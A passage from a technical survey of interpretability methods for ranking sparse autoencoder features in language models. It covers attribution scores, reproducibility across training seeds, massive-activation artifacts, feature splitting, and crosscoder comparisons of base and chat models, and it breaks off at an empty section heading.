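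Taken at face value, the negative correlations would be striking, because the score includes the firing rate as a factor, which pushes the correlation up. For rare features to score higher anyway, their effect when active would have to more than offset their lower firing rate.

But when only 2% of features are causal, a rank correlation between firing rate and membership in the causal set can't go beyond about ±0.24, even if the causal features are exactly the rarest or the most common ones. Many features with identical firing rates could raise this limit, but such ties usually come from dead features, which wouldn't help produce a correlation of −0.70. The reported values must therefore come from a looser definition of causal, from the continuous score, or from a comparison between whole SAEs, of which there were only about five per family. The paper doesn't specify which. A comparison between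 SAEs would be little help in choosing features within one.

The attribution method may also have shaped the result. Sarkar and Deka found that their score had a correlation of 0.84 with activation patching, which replaces a feature's value with its value from another run, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation, the last not statistically distinguishable from zero. A feature can therefore be causal by this score but have little effect when ablated. The main experiments used 200 texts of at most 512 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about ten times in total, too few for a stable average.

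Another of their experiments fits the rate-times-effect identity better. They replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one and kept the decoder directions unchanged. The number of features above the same attribution threshold rose from 328 to 3,040. They attribute this to the random encoder activating nearly every feature. But by their count, 97% of the features already fired on more than one token in 10,000 with the trained encoder, so the increase more likely came from features firing much more often or more strongly.

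The identity is also a reason for caution about Sarkar and Deka's main finding. As the dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B grew from 16,384 to about a million features, the number that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6 times, but the number above a fixed attribution threshold grew only 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. They conclude that most of the added features have little causal influence. But features in larger dictionaries tend to fire less often, and splitting divides one feature's effect among several, so average effects would fall even if each feature mattered as much as before when it fired. Separating the two explanations would require ablating a sample of features from each dictionary and comparing their effects only on texts where they fire.

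## Important features that a second training run does not reproduce

All the scores so far rank the features of one dictionary. If we train the SAE again on the same activations with a different seed, we get a different dictionary, and a feature that ranked near the top in the first may have no counterpart in the second. An interpretation based on such a feature reflects one training run and may tell us little about the model.

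### Matching features between two runs

Features have no fixed order, so number 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with number 12 in another. Researchers usually match features by direction. For a feature with decoder direction $d_j$, they compute the cosine with every decoder direction $d'_l$ in the second dictionary and keep the largest:

$$c_j=\max_l \frac{d_j\cdot d'_l}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d'_l\rVert}$$

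The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common rule counts a feature as recurring if $c_j$ is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Chance hardly ever produces such a match, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But 0.7 is not a strict standard, since a direction at that angle has only about half of its squared length along the other one. The rule also lets several features share a counterpart. Some researchers use the best one-to-one pairing instead, which hardly changes the results.

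In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as recurring in a second training run only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of about 33,000 features recurred for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Some of the features that did not recur were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in the second run had a cosine of only 0.10. A feature without a match can therefore still be meaningful, and any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

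Important features seem to recur more often than the rest, on average. We would expect this because both runs learn from the same activations, and a direction that strongly affects the output should be easier to find than one that hardly matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing a random set of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

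### The top 50 features by ablation

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the features that people select from a ranking. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They ran each model on the SAE's reconstruction and ranked the features by how much zero-ablating each one raised the loss. Then they checked which of the top 50 recurred in training runs with other seeds.

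In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythia models, the average number without a match ranged from 43.5 to 48 for the top 50 and from 19 to 27 for a random 50. In both Llama models, the top features also lacked matches more often than random ones, but the gap was smaller.

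The problem is confined to the most important features. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility had a rank correlation of +0.11 to +0.19 in every model, so more important features were slightly more likely to recur. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 46% of the top 150, 60% of the top 300 and 47% of all features. The problem doesn't show up in a correlation over the whole dictionary because 50 features among thousands have little effect on it.

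### How one direction produces dozens of unstable features

The cause is a small number of extremely large values in the model's activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the activation vectors can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur in two fixed places in the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly the same whatever the text is about, and the model depends on them as a kind of built-in constant. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early blocks of the model add these values and late blocks cancel them. Between those blocks, the affected numbers keep almost the same ratio to one another, so they lie along a single direction.

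That direction then accounts for most of the variance. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most. Suppose 1% of tokens have the value 1,000 along one direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is $0.01\times0.99\times1{,}000^2=9{,}900$. If all the other directions together have a variance of 300, this one accounts for 97% of the total, about the same share as PC1 in GPT-2. In the ten models, PC1 accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

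An SAE has to reconstruct this component accurately because errors along it are so costly. The simplest way is to have one feature that points along PC1. But several features that point only partly along it can do the job just as well if their other parts cancel out. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, and take two features with the decoder directions

$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u$$

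When both features have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. With an angle of 60 degrees and $a=100$, each feature has the value 100. Ablating $d_+$ leaves $50v-86.6u$, so the reconstruction loses half of the PC1 component and gains a large component along $u$ that is unrelated to the text. Ablating both features removes all of $100v$ but adds nothing along $u$, and the squared error is the same as for ablating one. At 80 degrees, ablating one feature causes more than eight times the squared error of ablating both.

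The TopK objective does not favour any of these solutions, as long as each stays within the limit on active features, so another seed may produce a pair built on a different direction $u'$. Both runs reconstruct PC1 perfectly, but at 60 degrees a feature from the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with a feature from the second, so neither run's features recur in the other.

Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for important features that a second training run does not reproduce. They found them by sorting features by $\cos^2$ of the angle between the decoder direction and the first principal component (PC1). Features with values below 0.01 recurred at the usual rate. The tiles were in a middle range, where at most 2.6% of features recurred. This range began at 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model. A few dictionaries had one or two features with values above 0.6, and these recurred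 in every run. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, which made up about 1% of the features that ever fire. Their share of the total importance was 2 to 66 times their share of these features.

To check whether the damage came from broken cancellation, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature at right angles to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, removing this part caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. A tile's high score therefore mostly reflects how one SAE happened to divide up PC1. PC1 itself matters to the model. In Qwen, removing 141 features aligned with PC1 raised the loss by 7.7, and removing only their parts along PC1 raised it by 6.1.

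Features that rank highly on gradient scores also often fail to recur in a second training run. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, 12.5% of the top 50 recurred for GPT-2, 6% for Pythia-1.4B and none for Qwen.

### Exceptions and remedies

In the two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features ranked by zero-ablation recurred. PC1 accounts for less of the variance in these models than in the others, which fits the explanation. But this exception depends on the score, since only 45.5% and 16% of the top 50 recurred when features were ranked by gradient times activation, both below the rate for the whole dictionary. Recurrence also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recurred.

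SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature values, are a more general exception. In the 60-degree example, one aligned feature needs a value of 100, while the pair needs 200 in total, so the penalty favours the aligned feature. In the eight models tested with this kind of SAE, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that this older design explained less of the variance in GPT-2 than a TopK SAE with about as many active features (83% compared with 89%). Adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE seems to avoid this loss. In GPT-2, it raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

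After this change, the features partly aligned with PC1 became reproducible, but they still made up 73% of the top 50. Someone looking for features about the content of the text would want to exclude them from the ranking even if they recur in every run.

Delisle and Tan propose two remedies that do this. The first removes the PC1 component from the activations, trains the SAE on what is left and adds the component back to the reconstruction. The second keeps the existing SAE and excludes from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, which removes only 0.7% to 3.9% of the features that ever fire. The table gives the percentage of features that recur, except for the larger Llama model, where retraining raised the percentage for the top 50 features from 38% to 84%.

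| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, retrained without PC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
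| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Excluding features works about as well as retraining and takes almost no compute, so it is the obvious choice for an existing dictionary. Retraining also improves the SAE itself, most in Qwen, where the reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by a third. Neither remedy raises the reproduction rate across all features, which stayed between 44% and 68%.

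An even simpler fix is to leave the first token of each text out of the loss used for ranking. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in a second run from 5.5% to 70%. It would probably not work in Qwen, where the first principal component still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

Recurring features are not necessarily more useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested the rankings on a task. They edited five of the top 50 features to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. Whichever ranking they used, it never worked in Pythia-160M and worked about 65% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. The corrected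 ranking is therefore better at finding features to edit, but still not very good in most of these models.

All the SAEs in the table were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, far fewer than most released dictionaries use, so the comparison doesn't show how often the top features of released dictionaries recur. Some of those dictionaries normalise the activations or drop extreme ones before training, which should reduce the problem. Anyone ranking features can calculate in a few minutes how much of the variance PC1 explains at their layer, then check how many of the top features align with PC1.

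### Splitting, absorption and redundancy

Tiles make single features look too important, but features can also look less important than they are when several of them share a concept. Suppose that removing a chatbot's entire representation of praise for the user's work would lower the average probability of flattery by 10 percentage points. If the dictionary splits this concept evenly over five features, ablating any one of them lowers the probability by 2 points. An unrelated feature whose ablation lowers it by 3 points then ranks above all five, although the whole concept has more than three times that effect.

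How to correct for this depends on how the concept is split. If each of the five features fires on a different fifth of the relevant replies, each has the full effect where it fires, so ranking by effect when active would rank them correctly. If all five fire together and each contributes a fifth of the effect, each feature's effect when active is also only a fifth, and no score for single features will show the concept's importance.

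*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) detected splitting by comparing how well one feature and two features predicted a property. For words that start with L, the second feature clearly improved the prediction, which suggests that the dictionary had split the concept. For words that start with N, it made little difference.

They also measured absorption, which distorts importance in both directions. If a feature for words that start with L stays inactive on "lion" because a "lion" feature fires instead, ablating the general feature has no effect on texts about lions, so its average effect understates its importance. Ablating the "lion" feature also removes the information about the first letter, so that feature looks more important than its label suggests. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and training longer may not reduce it. Ghosh, Mathai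 and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

Some evidence suggests that splitting is partly a problem of medium-sized dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. In some cases, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. They argue that larger dictionaries, with the right sparsity, keep the most common concepts and add rarer ones. If this also holds for the inner layers of chatbots, a larger dictionary would make general concepts easier to rank.

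Redundancy is harder to detect than splitting. If any one of the five praise features is enough for the model to produce flattery, ablating only one changes nothing, so all five get a score of zero. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a classifier that used SAE features from a video model to recognise actions. Removing the 50 features with the largest weights lowered its accuracy only from 19.1% to 16.3%. Removing 50 random features had almost no effect, so the selected features did matter, but the classifier kept most of its accuracy without them.

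### Ranking groups of features

We can avoid some of these distortions by ablating a group $G$ of features together:

$$E_G=F\Bigl(x-\sum_{i\in G}f_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr)-F(x)$$

Comparing this with the sum of the single effects shows how the features interact. The table uses invented numbers for the fall in the probability of flattery, in percentage points.

| How five features carry a concept | Ablating one | Sum of single effects | Ablating all five |
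|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each contributes a fifth | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Any one of them is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Their side effects cancel, as with tiles | 6 | 30 | 10 |

The concept matters equally in all three rows, but the unrelated feature worth 3 points ranks above the features in the first two rows and below those in the third. The tiles in GPT-2 resemble the third row. The rises in loss from ablating each of the top 50 features alone add up to 4.8, but ablating 455 features aligned with PC1 together, including all the tiles, raised loss by only 2.4.

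Large groups of features tend to have large effects whatever they contain, so a group's effect needs to be compared with that of random groups of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also matched the random groups on firing rate and activation strength. On one task that a model had to learn from examples in the prompt, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched random groups cut it to 93.6% on average. This control is especially useful for a ranking because it separates the effect of removing the chosen features from that of removing any nine features that fire often.

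The main difficulty is choosing the groups. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about $10^{22}$ possible groups of five, which is too many to test, so we have to propose groups by some criterion, such as similar decoder directions, similar labels or a tendency to fire together. Selecting features by their individual effects first would miss redundant features, since each scores zero on its own. Grouping by similar directions would miss features that carry the same information in different directions. It makes sense to try more than one criterion and test the resulting groups on texts that weren't used to choose them.

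### Rare features and recurring subspaces

Filtering a ranking to keep only features that recur in a second training run favours common features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, paired the features of independently trained SAEs for Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for features that fire at most about twice per million tokens, 0.84 for the large middle group and 0.96 for the most frequent features. The rarest and most frequent groups contained only 127 and 33 features, but the average rose at every step between them.

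One explanation for why runs learn different features comes from an experiment on an artificial dataset in which some groups of concepts are much more common than others. A group that was ten times as common as another got about 25 times as many of the SAE's features. This left few features for the rare concepts to share, and different runs could divide them up differently.

Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features recurred in all their runs and the rarest in none, but many features without a match fired more often than those that always recurred. Tiles are one reason to expect such exceptions. Still, if we required a match in a second run, a feature like "agrees with a user who is wrong", which fires in 3.1% of the replies, would be more likely to drop out than the feature for the full stop.

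The amount of training data also affects how many features match. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict rule, 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality. A missing match may therefore only mean that training was too short, and good reconstruction does not guarantee that features will recur. More data does not make every feature stable, since the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

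Gerasimov and colleagues argue that these remaining features are not just noise, because the space they span together recurs even though single unstable features rarely do. To show how this can happen, they built artificial data from 80 features that point in all directions and 20 that lie in one plane. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so the data doesn't favour a particular pair. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

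In real models, the evidence for shared subspaces is weaker. The unstable features in GPT-2 span a space with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, and two spaces that large overlap a lot by chance. Delisle and Tan compared the spaces spanned by PC1-aligned features in different runs, on a scale where 1 means that one space contains the other. GPT-2 scored 0.68, but random spaces of the same size would score 0.59. Pythia-6.9B scored 0.27, against 0.03 for random spaces, which is stronger evidence but still far from full agreement.

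A feature's direction can also recur in a second run without its effect recurring, because two features can share a direction and fire on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in image models by ablating a feature and, separately, its match from another run. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the output differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions both had cosines above 0.7.

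Li also tried to replace features that lacked a good match with a weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary. This should often have worked if a shared subspace were enough. In each setting, it worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs. The test covers only image models, and the weights came from just 500 images, but it suggests that a group of features from one run can't simply replace an unmatched feature from another.

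## Ranking by novelty against another dictionary or model

Novelty is always relative to a reference, and a feature counts as novel if it has no match there. With a second training run as the reference, Paulo and Belrose's matching rule would count 70% of the features in their Llama 3 8B dictionary as novel, although the two runs differed only in their seed. A match may be missing because the reference lacks the concept altogether, because the concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size to have a feature for it, or because the reference represents the concept in a form that the rule can't detect.

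### Adding features to a smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues compare a larger dictionary with a smaller one by moving features between them, a method they call SAE stitching. To test feature $i$ of the larger dictionary, they add its contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measure how the squared error changes. If the error falls, they call the feature novel, because it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the combined reconstruction includes it twice.

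Let $e=x-\hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the smaller SAE leaves unexplained. If the decoder direction has length 1, adding the feature changes the squared error by

$$\lVert e-f_i\,d_i\rVert^2-\lVert e\rVert^2=f_i^2-2f_i\,(e\cdot d_i)$$

This is negative when $e$ contains more than half of the feature's value along $d_i$. Suppose the feature has value 10 and the smaller SAE leaves 7 of that unexplained. Adding the feature overshoots by 3, and the squared error along $d_i$ falls from 49 to 9. If only 2 is unexplained, adding the feature overshoots by 8, and the error rises from 4 to 64. A feature can therefore fail the test even if the smaller dictionary misses 40% of it. As with ablation, the average over all tokens depends on how often the feature fires, so ranking by the size of the improvement favours common features.

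The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure". The SAE with 768 features has no counterpart, and its closest directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with this feature. On inputs where the feature fires, the smaller SAE's error is 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error is 13% higher. The feature is novel only in the sense that the smaller SAE lacks it, and few people would call it a discovery.

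There are too many combinations of features to test them all, so Leask and colleagues call a feature novel if its largest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary is below a threshold. Adding all the features below the threshold to the 768-feature dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, so this shortcut finds missing information.

The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Both values were chosen by checking at what cosine adding a feature stopped helping. A feature whose best cosine is 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but redundant in Gemma. A cosine threshold has no fixed meaning, so borrowing one from another model may produce a very different list of novel features.

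Composition could be one reason for the difference. A direction that mixes $n$ perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.41 for six. If the smaller dictionary can build "Einstein" from "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", the large dictionary's Einstein feature may have a cosine of at most 0.58 with any feature in the smaller one. It would then count as novel under the 0.7 rule, although the smaller SAE may already represent the same information.

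In GPT-2, 94% of features had a cosine above 0.7 with some feature in another dictionary of the same size, so about 6% would count as novel even with no difference in size. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in one of 768 features. Most of these are probably due to the larger size. The 6% baseline applies only to this kind of SAE, since other dictionaries differ far more between seeds.

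### Novelty by firing pattern

Features can also be matched by the tokens on which they fire. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, needed such a rule for a type of SAE designed to save storage. Each decoder direction can have nonzero entries in only a few positions, which are chosen at random before training. If a direction has 7 nonzero entries out of 512, its cosine with a direction spread evenly over all 512 can't exceed $\sqrt{7/512}$, or about 0.12, so the feature would count as novel under a cosine rule whatever it represents.

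The alternative is the Jaccard overlap. If one feature fires on the set of tokens $A$ and another on the set $B$, it is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Mendoza-Smith calls a feature novel if its best overlap with any feature of an ordinary SAE is below 0.1, and shared if it is above 0.5. This rule can mislead when a feature fires much less often than the features it is compared with. Suppose another dictionary has one broad flattery feature that fires in 700 of the 2,000 replies, including all 62 in which feature D fires. The overlap is 62/700, or 0.09, so D counts as novel, although it may only be a piece that feature splitting has separated from the broad one. Feature E, the rare surname, fires in a single reply and would count as novel unless some feature in the other dictionary fires in that reply and at most nine others.

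The experiments used one layer of the small model Pythia-70M and dictionaries of 4,096 features. The median novel feature fired on 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, depending on the dictionary, and the median shared feature fired on 2.5% or more. Only 20 to 57 features per dictionary counted as shared, so their median is not very reliable, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the formula.

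To find out how much rarity contributes, Mendoza-Smith built a null, a baseline with no real features. For each feature, he counted the tokens on which it fires, drew 20 random sets of that many tokens, and scored these sets against the ordinary SAE as if they were features. The share of random sets with an overlap below 0.1 measures how much "novelty" the firing rate alone would produce.

That share was 97% for the dictionary with 7 numbers per direction and 100% for the one with 200. The reason is simple. If a random set covers a share $p$ of the tokens and a reference feature fires on a share $q$, their expected overlap is about

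$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

which is never larger than $p$. Apart from chance fluctuations, a random set that covers less than 10% of tokens will therefore always count as novel.

The real features counted as novel in 85% and 60% of cases, both below the null. The paper's main text describes the novelty as well above the null, but the appendix with the detailed figures reports the opposite and concludes that rarity inflates the measure. A share below the null means that the features overlap with the ordinary SAE more than random sets would, so it can't show that any of them represent something new.

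A second, more useful baseline compares two ordinary SAEs that differ only in their seed. In that comparison, 68% of features counted as novel. The dictionary with 7 numbers per direction exceeded this by 17 percentage points, the one with 50 matched it, and the one with 200 fell below it. So only the 7-number dictionary differs from an ordinary SAE by more than a change of seed would explain. Its features were also harder to understand. Two language models gave 25 of them an average coherence rating of 2.83 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary SAE.

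Comparing the two shares within groups of features that have similar firing rates would be better still. Activation strength may matter too, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes control features matched on both.

### Crosscoders and the relative norm difference

When the reference is another model, two separate dictionaries would differ partly because of the models and partly because of the seeds. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. The usual application is to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model that its developer made from it by further training. Each feature has a single value $f_j(x)$ on a token but two decoder directions:

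$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

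Suppose feature D, "agrees with a user who is wrong", has a chat direction of length 2.0 and a base direction of length 0.1. Then $\Delta = \frac12(1+1.9/2.0) = 0.975$. The usual categories are "chat-only" from 0.9 to 1, "shared" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "base-only" from 0 to 0.1, so D is chat-only. At or above the 0.9 cutoff, the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. Unlike a ranking by the change in activation after fine-tuning, $\Delta$ is computed without test prompts and doesn't include the firing rate.

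### How shared features come to look chat-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only features are also present in the base model. The cause is the L1 penalty in the original design, which adds up

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

over all features. It creates two separate problems.

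They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a feature has the value 1 whenever it fires, and the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With squared errors and a penalty weight of 0.6, training shortens both directions by 0.3, leaving a length of 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so $\Delta$ is 1. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is below the cutoff. The base model's share of the concept then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

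In latent decoupling, a chat-only feature represents a concept in the chat model, while other features represent the same concept in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with directions of length 1. One shared feature with the value 5 incurs a penalty of $5\times(1+1)=10$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with the value 5, incur the same total penalty and reconstruct both models just as well as the shared feature. The training objective has the same value for both solutions, so a shared concept can appear on the list as something the chat model learned.

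To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues test how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature's chat contribution that fits these activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. They call this latent scaling. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

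If the feature and the concept are each either off or on at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is proportional to how often the concept is present when the feature fires. If the concept behind feature D is present in the chat model on 90% of the tokens where D fires and in the base model on 72%, the ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is 0.8, and D is not new. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error tests for shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, for decoupling.

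The ratio detects the concept only along the feature's direction in the chat model, so it would be near zero if the base model represented the same concept in a different direction. This is less of a worry after light fine-tuning than between unrelated models.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders with 73,728 features for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, 3,176 features were chat-only by the norm difference, but 2,132 of them had a ratio above 0.6. They also found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which is what decoupling would produce.

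They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature values across a batch of texts and has no penalty on length. This removes the pressure behind complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two active features count twice toward the limit, while one shared feature counts once. The table shows how many features the norm difference assigned only to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false by the 0.6 rule.

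| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

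The false share is between 50% and 98% with the L1 penalty and at most 13% with BatchTopK. But the BatchTopK lists are short, partly because the 0.9 cutoff is too strict for this design. In the first comparison, 301 BatchTopK features had scaling ratios below 0.2, so at least 167 of them missed the cutoff. The medical comparison had 13 such features, and none reached the cutoff. Ranking BatchTopK features by the norm difference and checking the top ones with latent scaling makes more sense than relying on the category.

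BatchTopK also favours shared features. If one feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model and another lowers it by 1.0 in only one model, training favours the first because it lowers the total error by 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number of genuine chat-only features didn't rise.

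Narrow fine-tuning leaves the two models only slightly different, so this preference may hide the features that matter. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder designed to favour small differences. It found at least one feature with a confirmed causal effect in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, while two BatchTopK baselines did so in four.

### Whether the chat-only features matter for the output

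A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what it writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model with its middle-layer activations replaced by those of the base model, plus the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of features:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones on 512 conversations. A set of features accounts for more of the difference between the two models the more it lowers this divergence.

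Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm difference, the top half lowered the divergence between the two models by 50% near the start of the responses, where the models differ most, while the bottom half lowered it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but sorting the same features by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. The norm difference is therefore a reasonable ranking score for the BatchTopK crosscoder but close to useless for the L1 crosscoder.

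The gap between 50% and 6% may be somewhat too large. If the experiment followed the formula exactly, it added the full chat contribution even where the base activations already contained part of the concept. This would overshoot most for features the two models share, which are more common in the bottom half. The halves may also differ in how often their features fire.

Many of the BatchTopK chat-only features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Another fires when the user states something false. But 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations on these markers alone, and the base model's everywhere else, reproduced the chat model's predictions at least as well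 as the more chat-specific half of the features did. Someone looking for a change in the model's values may therefore first have to sort through many features that respond to conversation format.

The dictionary is also incomplete, so a behaviour that chat training introduced may have no feature on the list. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as all their features combined.

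A high score also doesn't establish that the chat model learned a new concept. In about 60% of the 109 feature pairs with nearly identical directions, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. The base and chat models seem to represent these concepts the same way but use them in different contexts. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different contexts.

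### Scoring exclusivity by whether steering transfers

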